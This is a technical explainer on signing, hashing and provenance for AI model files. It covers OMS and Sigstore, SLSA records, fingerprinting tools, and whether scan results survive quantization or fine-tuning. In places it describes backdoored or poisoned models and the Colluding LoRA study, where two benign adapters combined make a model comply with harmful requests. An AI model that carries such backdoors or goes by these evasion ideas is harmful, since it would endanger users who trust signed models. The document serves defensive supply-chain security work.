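A transparency log is a public record that its operator can only add to. The log combines its entries in a Merkle tree. Software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one digest, the root, remains. Changing an old entry would change the root.

To prove that the log contains an entry, the log's operator supplies the neighbouring digest at each level, and the user's software uses these to recompute the root. Each level has half as many digests as the one below, so a proof for a log with a billion entries needs only about 30 digests (2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion). The signing library checks this proof automatically.

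A log entry doesn't prove that the publisher authorized a signature. If a thief steals a publisher's password and signs a backdoored model, Fulcio will issue a real certificate and Rekor will accept the entry. Users who check the model will see a valid signature from the right identity. But the thief can't hide the log entry, so the publisher can find a signature that none of its staff made. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a similar case, in which a rogue insider tries to release a model in the company's name.

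This protection depends on somebody watching the log. Sigstore tells signers to check it for entries under their own identity and has been developing a program to do so. Users will continue to accept the model until the publisher notices the false entry and warns them. Organisations can run private copies of Fulcio and Rekor, which keeps their signing activity confidential but prevents outsiders from watching the log for them.

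### Who signs models

Before OMS, few publishers on Hugging Face signed their commits, the individual changes they made to a repository. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse in the Hugging Face* (2023) found signed commits in 132 of 63,182 model repositories, or 0.21%. Only two verified organisations had any signed commits. Outsiders also had trouble checking these signatures because Hugging Face did not publish its users' public keys. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) had to rely on the label shown on Hugging Face's website.

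Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer led the work on `model-signing`, a dedicated library for signing models, and OpenSSF released version 1.0 on 4 April 2025. The OMS specification followed on 25 June. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in NGC since March 2025, so its first signatures must have used a version of the format that predates the specification.

NGC shows a "Signed" badge on these models. One of NVIDIA's examples is a 131-gigabyte copy of Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. Users check that copy with NVIDIA's certificate, so a successful check shows that NVIDIA published those files. The check doesn't show that they match the files Meta released, so users have to trust NVIDIA for that.

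Google tested a more automatic approach on Kaggle, its hub for models and datasets. According to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025), authors uploaded models as usual, and in the background Kaggle confirmed the uploader's identity, obtained a certificate from Sigstore and signed the model. Kaggle then displayed the status, and users could also verify the signature themselves. OpenSSF says in one place that it "integrated" OMS into Kaggle, but elsewhere calls the work a prototype and an experiment. HiddenLayer also described Google as prototyping, so the case study is weak evidence of a permanent service.

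Far more authors would probably take part if signing were automatic, but this would give the hub a great deal of power. CoSAI's claim that model signing completely removes the risk of a malicious or compromised hub altering a model is true only if the publisher signs the model before uploading it. When the hub both confirms the author's identity and makes the signature, an attacker who controls the hub can alter the model and sign it in the author's name. The author's best chance of discovering this is the transparency log.

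CoSAI's governing board approved its signing guidance on 29 September 2025. The guidance recommends OMS and describes three levels of maturity. An organisation first signs each model's files, then links the signatures of related models, and finally adds structured claims that software can check against the organisation's rules. An ordinary OMS signature belongs to the first level, and a signed scan result is the kind of structured claim expected at the third.

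CoSAI is an industry group and can't require anyone to follow its advice. Official rules have a broader focus. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) mentions the EU AI Act, which requires documentation and risk assessments for high-risk systems, and a US government framework that treats outside AI components as a risk to manage. A company could write the documentation and risk assessments without signing a model.

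By 2026, signing was available but far from routine. In its instructions for Granite, IBM called it an experimental feature and warned that it might change in incompatible ways. Red Hat had helped develop and explain the tools, but it noted in April 2025 that work described on its emerging-technologies blog was not part of its supported products unless it stated otherwise. Version 1.1.1 of the `model-signing` package, released in October 2025, was still labeled "Alpha", and it was still the latest version in the documentation in June 2026. DigiCert (2026), which sells digital certificates, announced a preview of its own model-signing service in April.

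Red Hat had also hoped for integration with Hugging Face, where signatures would reach the most users. Publishers can upload `model.sig` like any other file without the hub's help, but unless the hub checks it automatically, each user has to find the signature and know how to verify it. Help Net Security reported in April 2026 that many open repositories still gave limited cryptographic assurance of a model's origin.

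There seems to be no public count of models with OMS signatures, or of users who verify them. NVIDIA's catalog shows that a large publisher can sign everything it releases, but badges and download counts don't measure how many people verified the signatures. Many users may skip verification because it takes several steps. IBM's procedure requires them to install a particular version of the library, make sure that Git has downloaded the full weights, enter the right identity and login service, and exclude two sets of Git files.

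Many users also run a file that the original publisher never signed. People who run models on their own computers typically use a quantized version, usually made by someone other than the original publisher (Liu and Tsai, 2026, *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*).

### The cost of hashing a large model

Making a signature takes milliseconds, but the software must read every byte of the model to compute the digests. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that hashing GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion weights, takes up to 26 seconds on a computer's main processor (CPU). The model occupied about 8.6 gigabytes in their tests, so the speed was 0.33 gigabytes per second. At that speed, hashing NVIDIA's copy of Llama 3.1 would take six to seven minutes.

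Hashing time depends heavily on the hash function. Modern CPUs have special instructions for SHA-256, so it runs faster than some alternatives. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) estimates that checking 10,000 models of 50 gigabytes each with SHA-256 would take 50 to 100 hours, or 18 to 36 seconds per model. At that rate, a 5-gigabyte file for a laptop would take about two to four seconds. But the paper also estimates "several minutes" for one 100-gigabyte model, which is at least twice as slow per gigabyte. Both estimates are rough.

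Any of these delays is minor for someone who downloads one model and uses it for a month. They are more serious for a company that loads large models onto many servers and wants to check them every time.

#### Sentry

Sentry moves the hashing to a graphics processor (GPU), where most large models run anyway. Ordinary SHA-256 has to process data in order because each step uses the result of the one before. Sentry uses a Merkle tree, like the one in a transparency log. It divides the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, or about a million blocks for GPT2-XL. The GPU hashes many blocks at once, then combines the results in pairs until it reaches a single digest after about 20 rounds.

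A model's layers are usually scattered across the GPU's memory. Gan and Ghodsi tried copying them into one continuous block before hashing them, but this needed as much extra memory as the model itself. Hashing the layers in place needed only 54 extra megabytes for GPT2-XL and was usually the fastest method.

This in-place version was between 11 and 269 times as fast as the CPU. The largest gain was for GPT2-XL with SHA3, a hash function that is slow on CPUs. With SHA-256, it was at most 30 times as fast on the main test GPU and about 52 times as fast on a more powerful data-centre GPU. The CPU had 64 cores but hashed the model sequentially, so splitting the work among the cores would probably reduce the GPU's advantage. Signing the finished digest on the GPU took about 9 milliseconds.

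Sentry doesn't directly replace file checks. Its digest covers the weights in memory, so it won't match the SHA-256 digest of a model file in an ordinary OMS manifest. It also doesn't cover the chat template or scripts. Because Sentry checks weights as they reach the GPU, malicious code in a pickle file could run before the check begins. It is best suited to repeated checks of weights loaded from a safe format or from a file the user has already verified. Gan and Ghodsi's version works only on NVIDIA GPUs.

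#### Intel's design

Spoczynski and Melara of Intel also hash models on a GPU with a Merkle tree. If a model is too large for the GPU's memory, their program loads and hashes one piece at a time. They expect the time to hash a 100-gigabyte model to fall from minutes to seconds.

The claimed delay of less than a millisecond per gigabyte is possible only for weights that are already in the GPU's memory, because it requires a speed above 1,000 gigabytes per second. By the paper's own figures, the connection that brings data into the GPU carries 32 gigabytes per second, so just moving a 100-gigabyte model would take about three seconds.

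Their main security argument is that the CPU usually verifies the weights and then copies them to the GPU, so an attacker with access to the GPU's memory or to the connection could change them after the check. Hashing the weights on the GPU narrows this gap between check and use. To close it, Intel plans to combine the check with hardware that isolates both processors from the rest of the computer, but the GPU part of that protection was not yet available when they wrote.

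### What the signature leaves out

A valid signature doesn't show that a model is safe. Mir2k, the account that hid a trojan in two GGUF models, could have signed both with its own login, and the signatures would have verified. Google (2025) wrote that signing a model during training and verifying it before every use "guarantees that each model user can trust the model", provided nobody has compromised the training system. That claim is too strong if "trust" includes safety.

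CoSAI is more careful, noting that a signature doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. But it also suggests that signing makes producers immune to claims of negligence or liability when a model fails. It gives no legal basis for this, and signing could well have the opposite effect, because a valid signature on a harmful file is good evidence that the producer released it.

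Sharif writes in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, that Sigstore signs model files in storage but doesn't cover the models' training data or answers. A user of an online service can't tell from an OMS signature whether the signed model answered their question.

### Carrying other attestations beside OMS

OMS could carry more information in future. Its format has an optional section reserved for annotations, and Maruseac and colleagues planned to add details such as training data sources, model version and hardware. CoSAI suggests adding a model card, a structured description of a model, as a new field in the signed statement.

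Ralph Bean of Red Hat, posting as ralphbean in *OMS model signature and other attestations*, pointed out that build records and lists of a model's components can use the same statement and bundle formats as OMS. He proposed keeping these attestations separate instead of adding them to the OMS predicate or including their digests in the model signature.

Separate attestations suit scan results much better than the OMS signature does. If that signature covered the results, the publisher would have to sign the model again after every scan, and it would be signing a claim it had not checked itself.

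However, if a scanner's operator adds a separate file, `scan.sig`, to a folder that the publisher has already signed, OMS verification can fail because the new file isn't in the manifest. The user can tell the software to ignore that filename, but it will then also ignore anything an attacker puts in a file with that name.

To solve this, Bean wrote code that stores all the attestations in one file, `claims.jsonl`, with a complete bundle on each line. For example, the publisher's signature could be on the first line, followed by ExampleScan's clean result of 1 March and its "threats found" result of 21 March on the next two. The existing signatures stay valid when a line is added, but the remaining ones also stay valid when a line is deleted, so an attacker could still remove the 21 March result.

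The project does not appear to have released a version that uses the combined file. The documentation for version 1.1.1 still shows a single bundle in `model.sig`, and IBM's instructions use the same filename. For now, a scanner's operator can avoid interfering with OMS verification by publishing the scan result outside the signed folder, for example in a registry under the model file's digest.

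## How does a scan result connect to the record of where a model came from?

A scan result describes what a scanner found in a file, while a provenance record describes how someone made the file. In CoSAI's general form, a provenance claim attests that a model came from a certain process with certain inputs. Neither can replace the other. A company can honestly record that it trained a model on a dataset without knowing that an attacker had poisoned the data, and a scanner can find nothing wrong with a stolen model.

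Provenance records are most useful for problems that scanners are worst at detecting. For example, a scanner may well miss a backdoor that a model learned in training, but if somebody later discovers the poisoned data, the records can show which models were trained on it.

### One model's chain of records

Suppose a company takes another publisher's base model, fine-tunes it (trains it further) on its own data and releases the result. In this toy example, the dataset contains only the number 1, the base model contains only the word "world", and the released model contains only the word "hello".

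| Step | What the signed record claims | Signer |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Dataset 6b86b273 came from the listed sources | The team that compiled it |
| Base model | File 486ea462 is the publisher's release | The base model's publisher |
| Training | A job used 6b86b273 and 486ea462 to make 2cf24dba | The training platform |
| Release | File 2cf24dba is the company's model | The company |
| Scan | ExampleScan found no threats in 2cf24dba on 1 March | The scanner's operator |
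| Deployment | A server loaded 2cf24dba | The organisation that runs the server |

A program can use the digest on the server to find the file's scan result, release signature and training record. The training record lists 486ea462 as an input, so the program can then look for scans of the base model. If ExampleScan finds a backdoor in the base model in June, the company can search its training records for 486ea462 to find every model it built from that file. It can then examine those models, which may or may not have the backdoor.

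The digests also reveal gaps in the record of where a model came from. CoSAI considers it worthwhile to sign a model at the end of training and again at publication. If the two digests differ, someone changed the file in between. The reason may be innocent, such as a conversion to another format, but without a signed record of the conversion, the signatures don't link the published file to the trained one.

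A program can match a scan result directly to a provenance record only if their digests cover the same bytes. A training platform might record one digest for the whole model folder, while a scanner records the digest of a single weights file, so the two would not match. An OMS manifest can link the records if it contains both digests.

The program also has to find the records. SLSA recommends formats for attestations and bundles of them, but its entry for storage and lookup is still "TBD". A digest therefore identifies the right record but not where it is stored.

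Even when every digest matches, the user has to trust each signer. Separate signers make a false history harder to produce, because an attacker has to compromise several of them. If the company signed all six records with one key, anyone who stole that key could rewrite the whole chain.

### SLSA build provenance

SLSA's build provenance is a predicate that describes how a build platform produced a file. It was made for ordinary software, but a training job has the same basic parts: inputs, settings, a platform and an output. The main part of the toy model's record could look like this, with short names in place of web addresses:

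```json
{
  "buildDefinition": {
    "buildType": "Example fine-tuning job v1",
    "externalParameters": {
      "baseModel": "base-model.bin",
      "passesOverData": 3
    },
    "resolvedDependencies": [
      {
        "name": "training-data.txt",
        "digest": { "sha256": "6b86b273…" }
      },
      {
        "name": "base-model.bin",
        "digest": { "sha256": "486ea462…" }
      }
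    ]
  },
  "runDetails": {
    "builder": { "id": "Example training platform" }
  }
}
```

The released model's digest, 2cf24dba, goes in the subject of the surrounding in-toto statement. The builder's identity represents everything, including the hardware and the staff, that the user has to trust to run the job faithfully and record it correctly. SLSA requires users' software to accept only specific pairs of signer and builder. For example, GitHub can sign for its own build service but not for Google's.

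The external parameters are the customer's choices, and at SLSA's Build Level 3 the platform must record all of them. Even at that level, the platform only has to make a best effort to list the dependencies. If a training script downloads a second dataset while it runs, that dataset may be missing from the record. So when the list shows one base model and one dataset, a user can't conclude that nothing else went into the model.

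Build provenance has no field for a scan result. A platform could add a custom field, but SLSA advises that ignoring such a field should never turn a rejection into an acceptance. A custom "threats found" field would break this rule, because software that didn't recognize the field would ignore it and accept the file. For other kinds of claim, SLSA recommends choosing or inventing a suitable predicate.

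SLSA (2025) released version 1.2 of its specification in November 2025, adding a Source Track for how developers write, review and manage source code. A Dependency Track, then still in development, may matter more for models because their behaviour depends heavily on data and base models from elsewhere.

### Bills of materials

A bill of materials lists a product's components. CycloneDX and SPDX are two standard formats for software bills of materials, and developers have extended both to AI. The CycloneDX version is called an ML-BOM.

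A bill of materials can cover much more than a single training job. *Models don’t have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) lists what a bill could record for a model: its base models, merges with other models, major datasets, licences and training services. The bill could also name the models that generated synthetic training data or scored the model's answers during training, and any organisation that can still access or update the model after deployment.

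The publisher usually has to compile the bill of materials, because nobody else knows everything it must list. Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, objects that CycloneDX and SPDX describe a model's ancestry without cryptographic verification. This is a fair criticism of an unsigned bill, but a publisher can sign it. SLSA lists SPDX as one of the predicates an in-toto statement can carry.

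Chang and colleagues' list does not include scan results. As with an OMS signature, it is better to keep these in a separate scan attestation, which should name the same file digest as the bill. A bill that identifies a base model only as "Llama 3.1 8B" can't be matched to a scan this way, because many different files have that name.

### The IETF draft

Sharif's document, dated 31 March 2026, is an individual proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, not an adopted standard. It was due to expire on 2 October unless someone updated or replaced it.

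The draft defines five signed records. The first covers the training data. The training pipeline hashes every document, combines the digests in a Merkle tree and signs the root, so the provider can later prove that one document was in the dataset without revealing the rest. The next three cover the weights, an optional quantization and the deployment. The deployment record ties a new signing key to the running model, and that key then signs each answer. In Sharif's examples, a different authority issues each of the first four records.

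Each record includes the digest of the one before it. This fixes their order, so nobody can insert a scan result between two existing records without signing the later ones again. A scan result would have to link to a record through a file digest instead. The draft's digest for the original model covers only the weight tensors, so it wouldn't match a scanner's digest of the whole file. The quantization record does include the digest of the quantized file, which a scan of a GGUF file could use.

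The draft has no field for a scan of the model file. The closest field covers screening the training data for poison, and it records the method, the date and the number of documents flagged. Sharif's example reports none flagged among 15 million. But Sharif also cites research in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise a model. In a dataset of 15 million, that is about one document in 60,000, so the screening would have to be extremely sensitive for a count of zero to be good evidence that the data is clean.

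The procedure for checking the full chain also skips the quantization record. It goes straight from the deployment record to the original weights, even though the deployed model may be quantized.

| Record | What it covers | Signer | Place for a model scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLSA build provenance | One job, with its inputs and output | The build or training platform | No dedicated field |
| AI bill of materials | Parent models, data, licences and services | Usually the publisher, if anyone | Best kept in a separate attestation |
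| IETF draft | Data, weights, quantization, deployment and answers | A separate issuer for each stage | None, though it has a field for data screening |

### Atlas: records backed by trusted hardware

All these records depend on someone reporting the training honestly. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a system from Intel Labs that uses hardware to make part of that reporting trustworthy. It suits a company that rents computers for training but doesn't fully trust the provider, the model hub or its own suppliers of data and models.

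Atlas handles a training job in five steps:

1. A program called the attestation client, which runs in the provider's system, computes the digest of every input.
2. A verification service checks these digests against known good values in a transparency log. It also checks the signed history of each input, as far back as the user's policy requires.
3. The job runs in a trusted execution environment, which shuts out other software. The hardware measures the job's own software before it begins.
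4. When the job ends, the client computes the output's digest and signs a record of the job with a key generated in the protected environment.
5. The record includes the digest of each input's own attestation and goes into the log.

A dishonest employee of the provider could not simply write a false record, because the signing key belongs to the protected environment. This holds only if the hardware is secure. Atlas assumes the hardware has no known vulnerabilities and doesn't defend against physical attacks or attacks that infer secrets from side effects such as timing.

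The prototype works with Kubeflow, an open-source tool for running machine-learning jobs. It stores its records as C2PA manifests in a modified version of Rekor, Sigstore's log. The protected environment is Intel TDX, which isolates an entire virtual machine. The attestation client runs in a container next to the job, so the training pipelines needed little change.

Atlas was tested on two fine-tuning pipelines. One adapted BERT, an older language model. The other adapted BGE reranker, which sorts search results by relevance, in versions built on the small models Gemma-2B and MiniCPM-2B. Atlas added less than 8% to training time in every test. For BERT, most of the extra time went into generating manifests. Verification time grew in proportion to model size, but reusing earlier checks and running others in parallel cut it by up to half.

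Spoczynski and colleagues call these measurements preliminary. The test models were small, and the prototype protects only work done on the CPU, while companies train large models mostly on GPUs. They acknowledge that hardware attestation for GPUs was still a problem. They also based their security analysis on the design and reported no attempted attacks, so the tests are better evidence that Atlas has acceptable overhead for small jobs than that it would stop a determined insider.

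Atlas doesn't scan models for threats. If the expected dataset is poisoned, its digest will still match the known good value and Atlas will produce a valid record. A scanner could run as one more job in the chain, taking the model file as input and producing the scan result as output. The Atlas paper suggests a similar extension based on Laminator, a system that uses trusted hardware to certify properties of a model.

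### Mathematical proofs in place of hardware

Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, propose replacing trust in the hardware with mathematical proof. Their framework has two main tools. A cryptographic commitment lets a company fix a piece of data, such as a model's weights, without revealing it, and prevents the company from substituting something else later. A zero-knowledge proof lets the company show that a statement about the data is true without revealing anything more.

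A company could, for example, commit to a secret dataset and secret weights, then prove that a stated training algorithm produced those weights from that dataset. The framework divides a model's life into six stages: checking the raw data, preparing it, training, evaluation, use, and removing the influence of particular training data. A proof at each stage would show that the stage's inputs were the previous stage's outputs.

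Unlike Atlas, this approach wouldn't require a user to trust a chip maker, but it was much further from practical use. Nobody had built the whole pipeline when Balan and colleagues wrote. The proofs require a lot of computation, and existing pipelines couldn't fully verify the data-preparation stage. Researchers had also mostly designed proofs for single stages, and these proofs don't link together easily.

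The approach would be most useful for scan results on secret models. In principle, a company could prove that a given scanner had returned "no threats found" for weights that outsiders are not allowed to see. For a public model file, anyone who doubts the result can run the scanner again.

### Inferring origin from the weights

Most provenance methods don't work for a model that has no records or false ones. Cisco's Model Provenance Kit, a free tool released in April 2026, compares two models directly and estimates whether they share an origin. The tool works in two stages, according to Help Net Security.

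Stage 1 compares the models' settings and structure before loading any weights, and classifies models with identical architecture specifications as related. If this description is literally accurate, an attacker could pass off a model as a relative of a trusted one by copying the trusted model's architecture. The description also conflicts with the Model Provenance Constitution, in which Cisco states that shared architecture doesn't make models related. The actual rule is presumably stricter, because the kit correctly separated Llama 2 from OpenLLaMA, which has the same architecture but was trained from scratch.

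If stage 1 doesn't settle the matter, stage 2 compares the weights in five ways:

| Signal | What the kit compares |
|---|---|
| Embedding anchor similarity | Geometric relationships between the lists of numbers that represent tokens |
| Embedding norm distribution | The overall sizes of those lists |
| Norm layer fingerprint | Small normalization layers, which fine-tuning barely changes |
| Layer energy profile | How the strength of the weights varies from the first layer to the last |
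| Weight-value cosine | The weights themselves, in a sample of matching layers |

The last signal uses a standard measure of how closely two lists of numbers, *a* and *b*, point in the same direction:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

If fine-tuning changes the weights 3 and 4 to 3 and 4.1, the cosine between the old and new weights is about 0.9999. For the many weights of two independently trained models, it is close to 0. The kit combines the five signals into a score between 0 and 1, leaving out any it can't compute. It doesn't count similar tokenizers because developers often reuse them. For instance, StableLM and Pythia have the same tokenizer but unrelated weights.

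Cisco tested the kit on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs of models, counting a score of 0.70 or more as a match. It classified 107 of the 111 pairs (96.4%) correctly. The published precision (98.1%) and recall (94.6%) imply that it missed three related pairs and wrongly linked one unrelated pair. It found every ordinary fine-tuned or quantized copy. The errors involved drastic changes, such as training a 4-layer model to imitate a 12-layer one.

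The kit can also search for a model's relatives among about 150 base models. At the test's rate of one false match in 56 (1.8%), a model unrelated to any of the 150 would falsely match two or three of them. The real number is probably lower because Cisco deliberately included confusing pairs in the test, but a single match in a large search is still weaker evidence than one would expect from the 96.4% figure.

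#### A test on models with known parents

Chang and colleagues, from the companies Cisco and VAIL, tested the kit's weight score on NVIDIA's Nemotron models. NVIDIA built some of them from Alibaba's Qwen models, some from Meta's Llama and some from its own base models. For each Nemotron model, the researchers found the 15 most similar models in a catalog of 184.

Qwen models made up 12.0% of the catalog but 20.9% of the nearest neighbours of the 22 Nemotron models with Qwen parents. They made up 11.9% of the nearest neighbours of Nemotron models built from NVIDIA's own models, and 0% for those built from Llama. VAIL's separate method, which compares how models respond to fixed inputs, ranked the three groups in the same order.

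The averages match the documented history, but 20.9% of the 15 closest matches is only about three models. Even for a model that did descend from Qwen, most of the closest matches had other names. Some of those were probably other Nemotron models with Qwen parents. Chang and colleagues treat a fingerprint as a signal that can justify further investigation, not as proof of descent.

Cisco's constitution sets a higher standard for calling one model a descendant of another. It requires official documentation that names the parent and the method, a direct check of the model files, or authoritative outside analysis. In unclear cases it treats the models as independent, because a false link could lead to an unfair licensing accusation. This default is less suitable for security, because someone tracing a backdoor would usually rather examine a few unrelated models than miss an infected one. Cisco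 does expect manual reviews and other safeguards to catch missed links, though.

### CrowdStrike's proposal to allow or block models

The security company CrowdStrike has applied for a patent on using a model's origin to decide whether a computer may run it. Southgate, Dinu and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Provenance of ML/AI Models*, describe a procedure that begins when CrowdStrike's software on a computer encounters a model:

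1. The software sends the digests of the model's files to an online service.
2. The service looks for them in a database of models it has already assessed.
3. If they match, the service applies the known model's assessment and tells the software to allow or block the new one.
4. If they don't match, the service runs further tests. In one version, the user's computer calculates similarity values from the model, and the service compares them with those of known models.

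The service can also choose tests at random, which makes it harder for an attacker to prepare for them. The application dates from November 2024 and was published on 7 May 2026. It describes an invention, so it isn't evidence that CrowdStrike offers such a service or that the tests work.

The first test is as sound as matching a signed scan result to a file by its digest, but the user has to trust CrowdStrike's database instead of checking a signature.

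Similarity to a known safe model is a weak reason to allow another model. Southgate and colleagues suggest that a similar model may be safe to run, but an attacker who adds a backdoor to a trusted model may change its weights very little. Comparing weights would also miss rewritten chat templates like those in Mir2k's models. Similarity to a known malicious model is a better reason to block a file, or at least to scan it, because a false alarm usually does less harm than an infection.

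### Resemblance and signed claims

A signed provenance record can name the exact parent file, the process that changed it and the party making the claim. But the signer can lie or leave something out, and many models have no signed record.

A fingerprint needs no cooperation from the publisher, and editing a model's description won't change it. But it usually identifies a family of models rather than one file, and resemblance alone doesn't show which of two models came first. Similar training data or a shared teacher model can also make unrelated models behave alike. A fingerprint doesn't supply the parent's digest, so a program can't use it to attach the parent's scan result with any certainty.

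Cisco or another operator could sign a similarity score along with the digests of both models. The signature would show who had compared which files, but a score of 0.85 would still be an estimate. The signed record would be most useful for checking a publisher's claims. If a signed bill of materials lists Llama as a model's parent but the kit finds a close match with Qwen instead, the user has good reason to ask for the training record before running the model.

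## Does a signed scan result survive fine-tuning, conversion and quantization?

A scan result applies to one digest, so it no longer applies once someone changes any byte that the digest covers. The operator's signature still verifies, but the signed statement describes the file as it was before the change, not the file the user has.

Any change to the bytes a signed result covers, whether a corrected spelling mistake in the metadata or a full retraining, means the file no longer matches the result. A result that covers only the weights file still applies after someone edits the README beside it.

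| Change | Does the old result still match? | What to scan |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming the file | Yes | Nothing |
| Converting the format | No | The whole new file |
| Fine-tuning | No | The new weights and any other file that changed |
| Adding a separate adapter | Yes, for the base model alone | The adapter, and the base model with the adapter loaded |
| Merging models or adapters | No | The merged file |
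| Quantization | No | The quantized file |

Similarly, CoSAI expects a new publisher's signature for every model made by retraining, fine-tuning, distilling or quantizing another. Spoczynski and Melara estimate that a company may have to verify dozens of model variants a day.

### Renaming and conversion

Renaming a file doesn't affect its scan result. The in-toto *Statement layer specification* uses a vulnerability scan as its example of a statement that could omit the file's name.

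A statement can list several digests of the same file, made with different hash functions, and in-toto counts the file as a match if any one of them agrees. Attackers can construct two different files with the same digest under MD5, an old and broken hash function. If an operator's statement included an MD5 digest, an attacker could submit a harmless file for scanning and distribute a harmful one that matches it. The user's software should therefore ignore every digest except those from strong functions such as SHA-256.

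Renaming one file in a signed folder doesn't affect whether the scan result matches, but it makes a publisher's OMS signature fail verification because the manifest also records paths.

A model always needs a new scan after format conversion. Converting a pickle to safetensors should remove any code in the pickle, so an old "threats found" result may no longer be accurate. An old "no threats found" result may also be wrong, because the converter may have added a threat.

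Even an honest conversion can produce different files, depending on the converter version. Liu and Tsai converted a small Qwen model from the provider's safetensors files to a full-precision GGUF file. When they used the converter version the publisher had named, their file was identical to the published one. A newer version produced the same weights but different metadata, so a scan result for the published file would not have matched the new file.

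CoSAI allows someone who has verified claims about a model to forward them into the attestations for a new model made from it. For a scan result, the forwarded claim has to keep the parent model's digest. For example, ExampleScan's operator signed the claim "ExampleScan found no threats in the parent file." If whoever converts the model shortens this to "no threats found" and attaches it to the new file, it becomes a claim about the new file that nobody has checked.

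### Fine-tuning, adapters and merges

Fine-tuning changes some or all of the weights, so the new weights file needs a full scan, including another search for learned backdoors. The new training data could have introduced a backdoor, and one in the base model may have survived. Scan results for the tokenizer and other unchanged files remain valid.

Spoczynski and Melara's Merkle tree lets software rehash only the parts of a model that fine-tuning changed. This saves hashing time but doesn't shorten the search for backdoors, because the model's behaviour depends on how the changed and unchanged weights work together.

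In C2PA's guidance, a fine-tuned model's manifest lists the base model and the fine-tuning dataset as ingredients, so a user can also look up the base model's scan results.

Many developers fine-tune with LoRA, a method that leaves the base model unchanged and trains a small set of extra weights called an adapter. They can distribute the adapter as a separate file, but it works only with the base model. The base model keeps its digest and scan result, and the adapter can have its own scan result, but neither result covers the two running together.

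*Colluding LoRA* (Ding, 2026) shows why the combination needs its own check. Ding made two adapters, one for writing style and one for mathematics, and tested them on three language models. With either adapter alone, a Qwen model complied with none of the harmful requests in a standard test set. With both loaded, it complied with 91% or 100% of them, depending on which program judged the answers. The requests needed no trigger phrase. In a control test on one model, pairing either adapter with an unrelated coding adapter had no such effect.

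The experiment shows that a scanner could examine every adapter on a hub one at a time and still miss the problem. It doesn't show how common the problem is, because Ding built these adapters on purpose. Checking combinations on a hub is difficult, since 10,000 adapters have almost 50 million possible pairs and even more groups of three. A user has a much easier task because they need to check only the combination they plan to run.

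An in-toto statement that reports that result with the base model and both adapters as subjects could look like three separate clean results. The predicate should therefore record that the scanner loaded the files together and the strength at which it applied each adapter, since users can change that strength.

Merging makes the combination permanent. For two adapters, the software adds their changes to the base weights:

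W_merged = W₀ + ΔW₁ + ΔW₂

If a base weight is 5 and the adapters change it by +1 and −2, the merged weight is 4. Saving the merged weights produces an ordinary model file with its own digest, which a scanner can check like any other. Some software merges adapters only in memory, which leaves no new file to scan, so the scan result has to name the base and adapter files.

### What determines a quantized file

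Quantized files for home computers usually store weights in small blocks, with a short whole-number code for each weight and a scale for the block. Each weight is roughly the scale times its code. With a scale of 0.3, for example, the weights 0.9, −0.4 and 0.1 get the codes 3, −1 and 0, which the program converts back to 0.9, −0.3 and 0.

Liu and Tsai describe the quantized file *Q* as the output of a transformation *T*:

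Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E)

- *W* is the full-precision weights.
- *θ* is the recipe, which sets the number format for each tensor.
- *C* is the calibration data, a table of how much each weight matters, measured by running the model on sample text. Some quantized files don't use it.
- *M* is everything else in the file, such as the tokenizer, chat template and metadata.
- *E* is the environment, meaning the version of the quantization program, the compiler that built it, the type of processor and the settings for arithmetic.

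A publisher who signs *W* fixes only one of these five inputs, so someone who downloads *Q* can't tell from the signature whether *Q* is the right output. If they know the other inputs, they could check by running *T* themselves and comparing digests.

### An audit of 198 repositories

In August 2026, Liu and Tsai checked whether an outsider could use published information to rebuild the files in the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. They examined the first few megabytes of one typical file from each of the 198 repositories that had GGUF weights, and also searched the repositories' model cards.

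None of the 198 repositories had enough on record for an exact rebuild, but for 148 of them (75%), an outsider could obtain full-precision weights and any calibration data the file was known to use. That count includes cases where the weights came from the declared base model's repository and may not be the exact version the publisher quantized. Only 111 repositories supplied a full-precision GGUF file themselves.

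All 198 files lacked a record of the environment. Nineteen model cards gave the version of llama.cpp, the open-source program GGUF was designed for, but none gave the compiler, the processor type or the arithmetic setting. The lack of records was partly inevitable, because GGUF has no standard field for this information. The count measures only what publishers write down. The rebuild trials show that an outsider could still reproduce at least three of the 198 files by guessing the environment.

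### Rebuilding the files

For the trials, Liu and Tsai chose four Qwen repositories from bartowski, a publisher who discloses more than most. Each repository supplied its full-precision weights, calibration data and llama.cpp version. The researchers tried to rebuild two files from each, one at about 4 bits per weight and one at about 8.

When the researchers used only the information on the model card, one of the eight files matched. The card left out the full recipe and the arithmetic setting used to build the quantization program. A label such as "Q4_K_M" suggests a standard mix of number formats, but the publisher had chosen different formats for some tensors. The researchers could copy these choices from the header of the finished file.

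Once they supplied both, seven of the eight files matched on x86, the processor type in most desktop PCs, and five matched on arm64, the type in recent Macs and most phones.

| File | x86 | arm64 |
|---|---|---|
| Three small Qwen3.5 models, 4-bit | All three match | All three match |
| Three small Qwen3.5 models, 8-bit | All three match | One matches |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 8-bit | Matches | Matches |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 4-bit | No match | No match |

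The two 8-bit files that failed on arm64 each differed in a single tensor. Some of its blocks contained only zeros, which the two processors stored with different codes. This changed the files' bytes and therefore their digests, even though the values were the same.

The publisher made the 4-bit file of the 7B model with an older version of llama.cpp, whose build depended on the processor it was compiled on. Liu and Tsai tried six configurations, and the best one reproduced 170 of the file's 339 tensors. They never found the environment the publisher had used.

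The recipe mattered for other files too. One of the small Qwen models came in 23 quantized versions. None matched when the researchers used only its label, but all 23 matched on x86 once they supplied the recipe. For a model from IBM's Granite family, the recipe raised the number of matching tensors from 263 of 363 to all 363.

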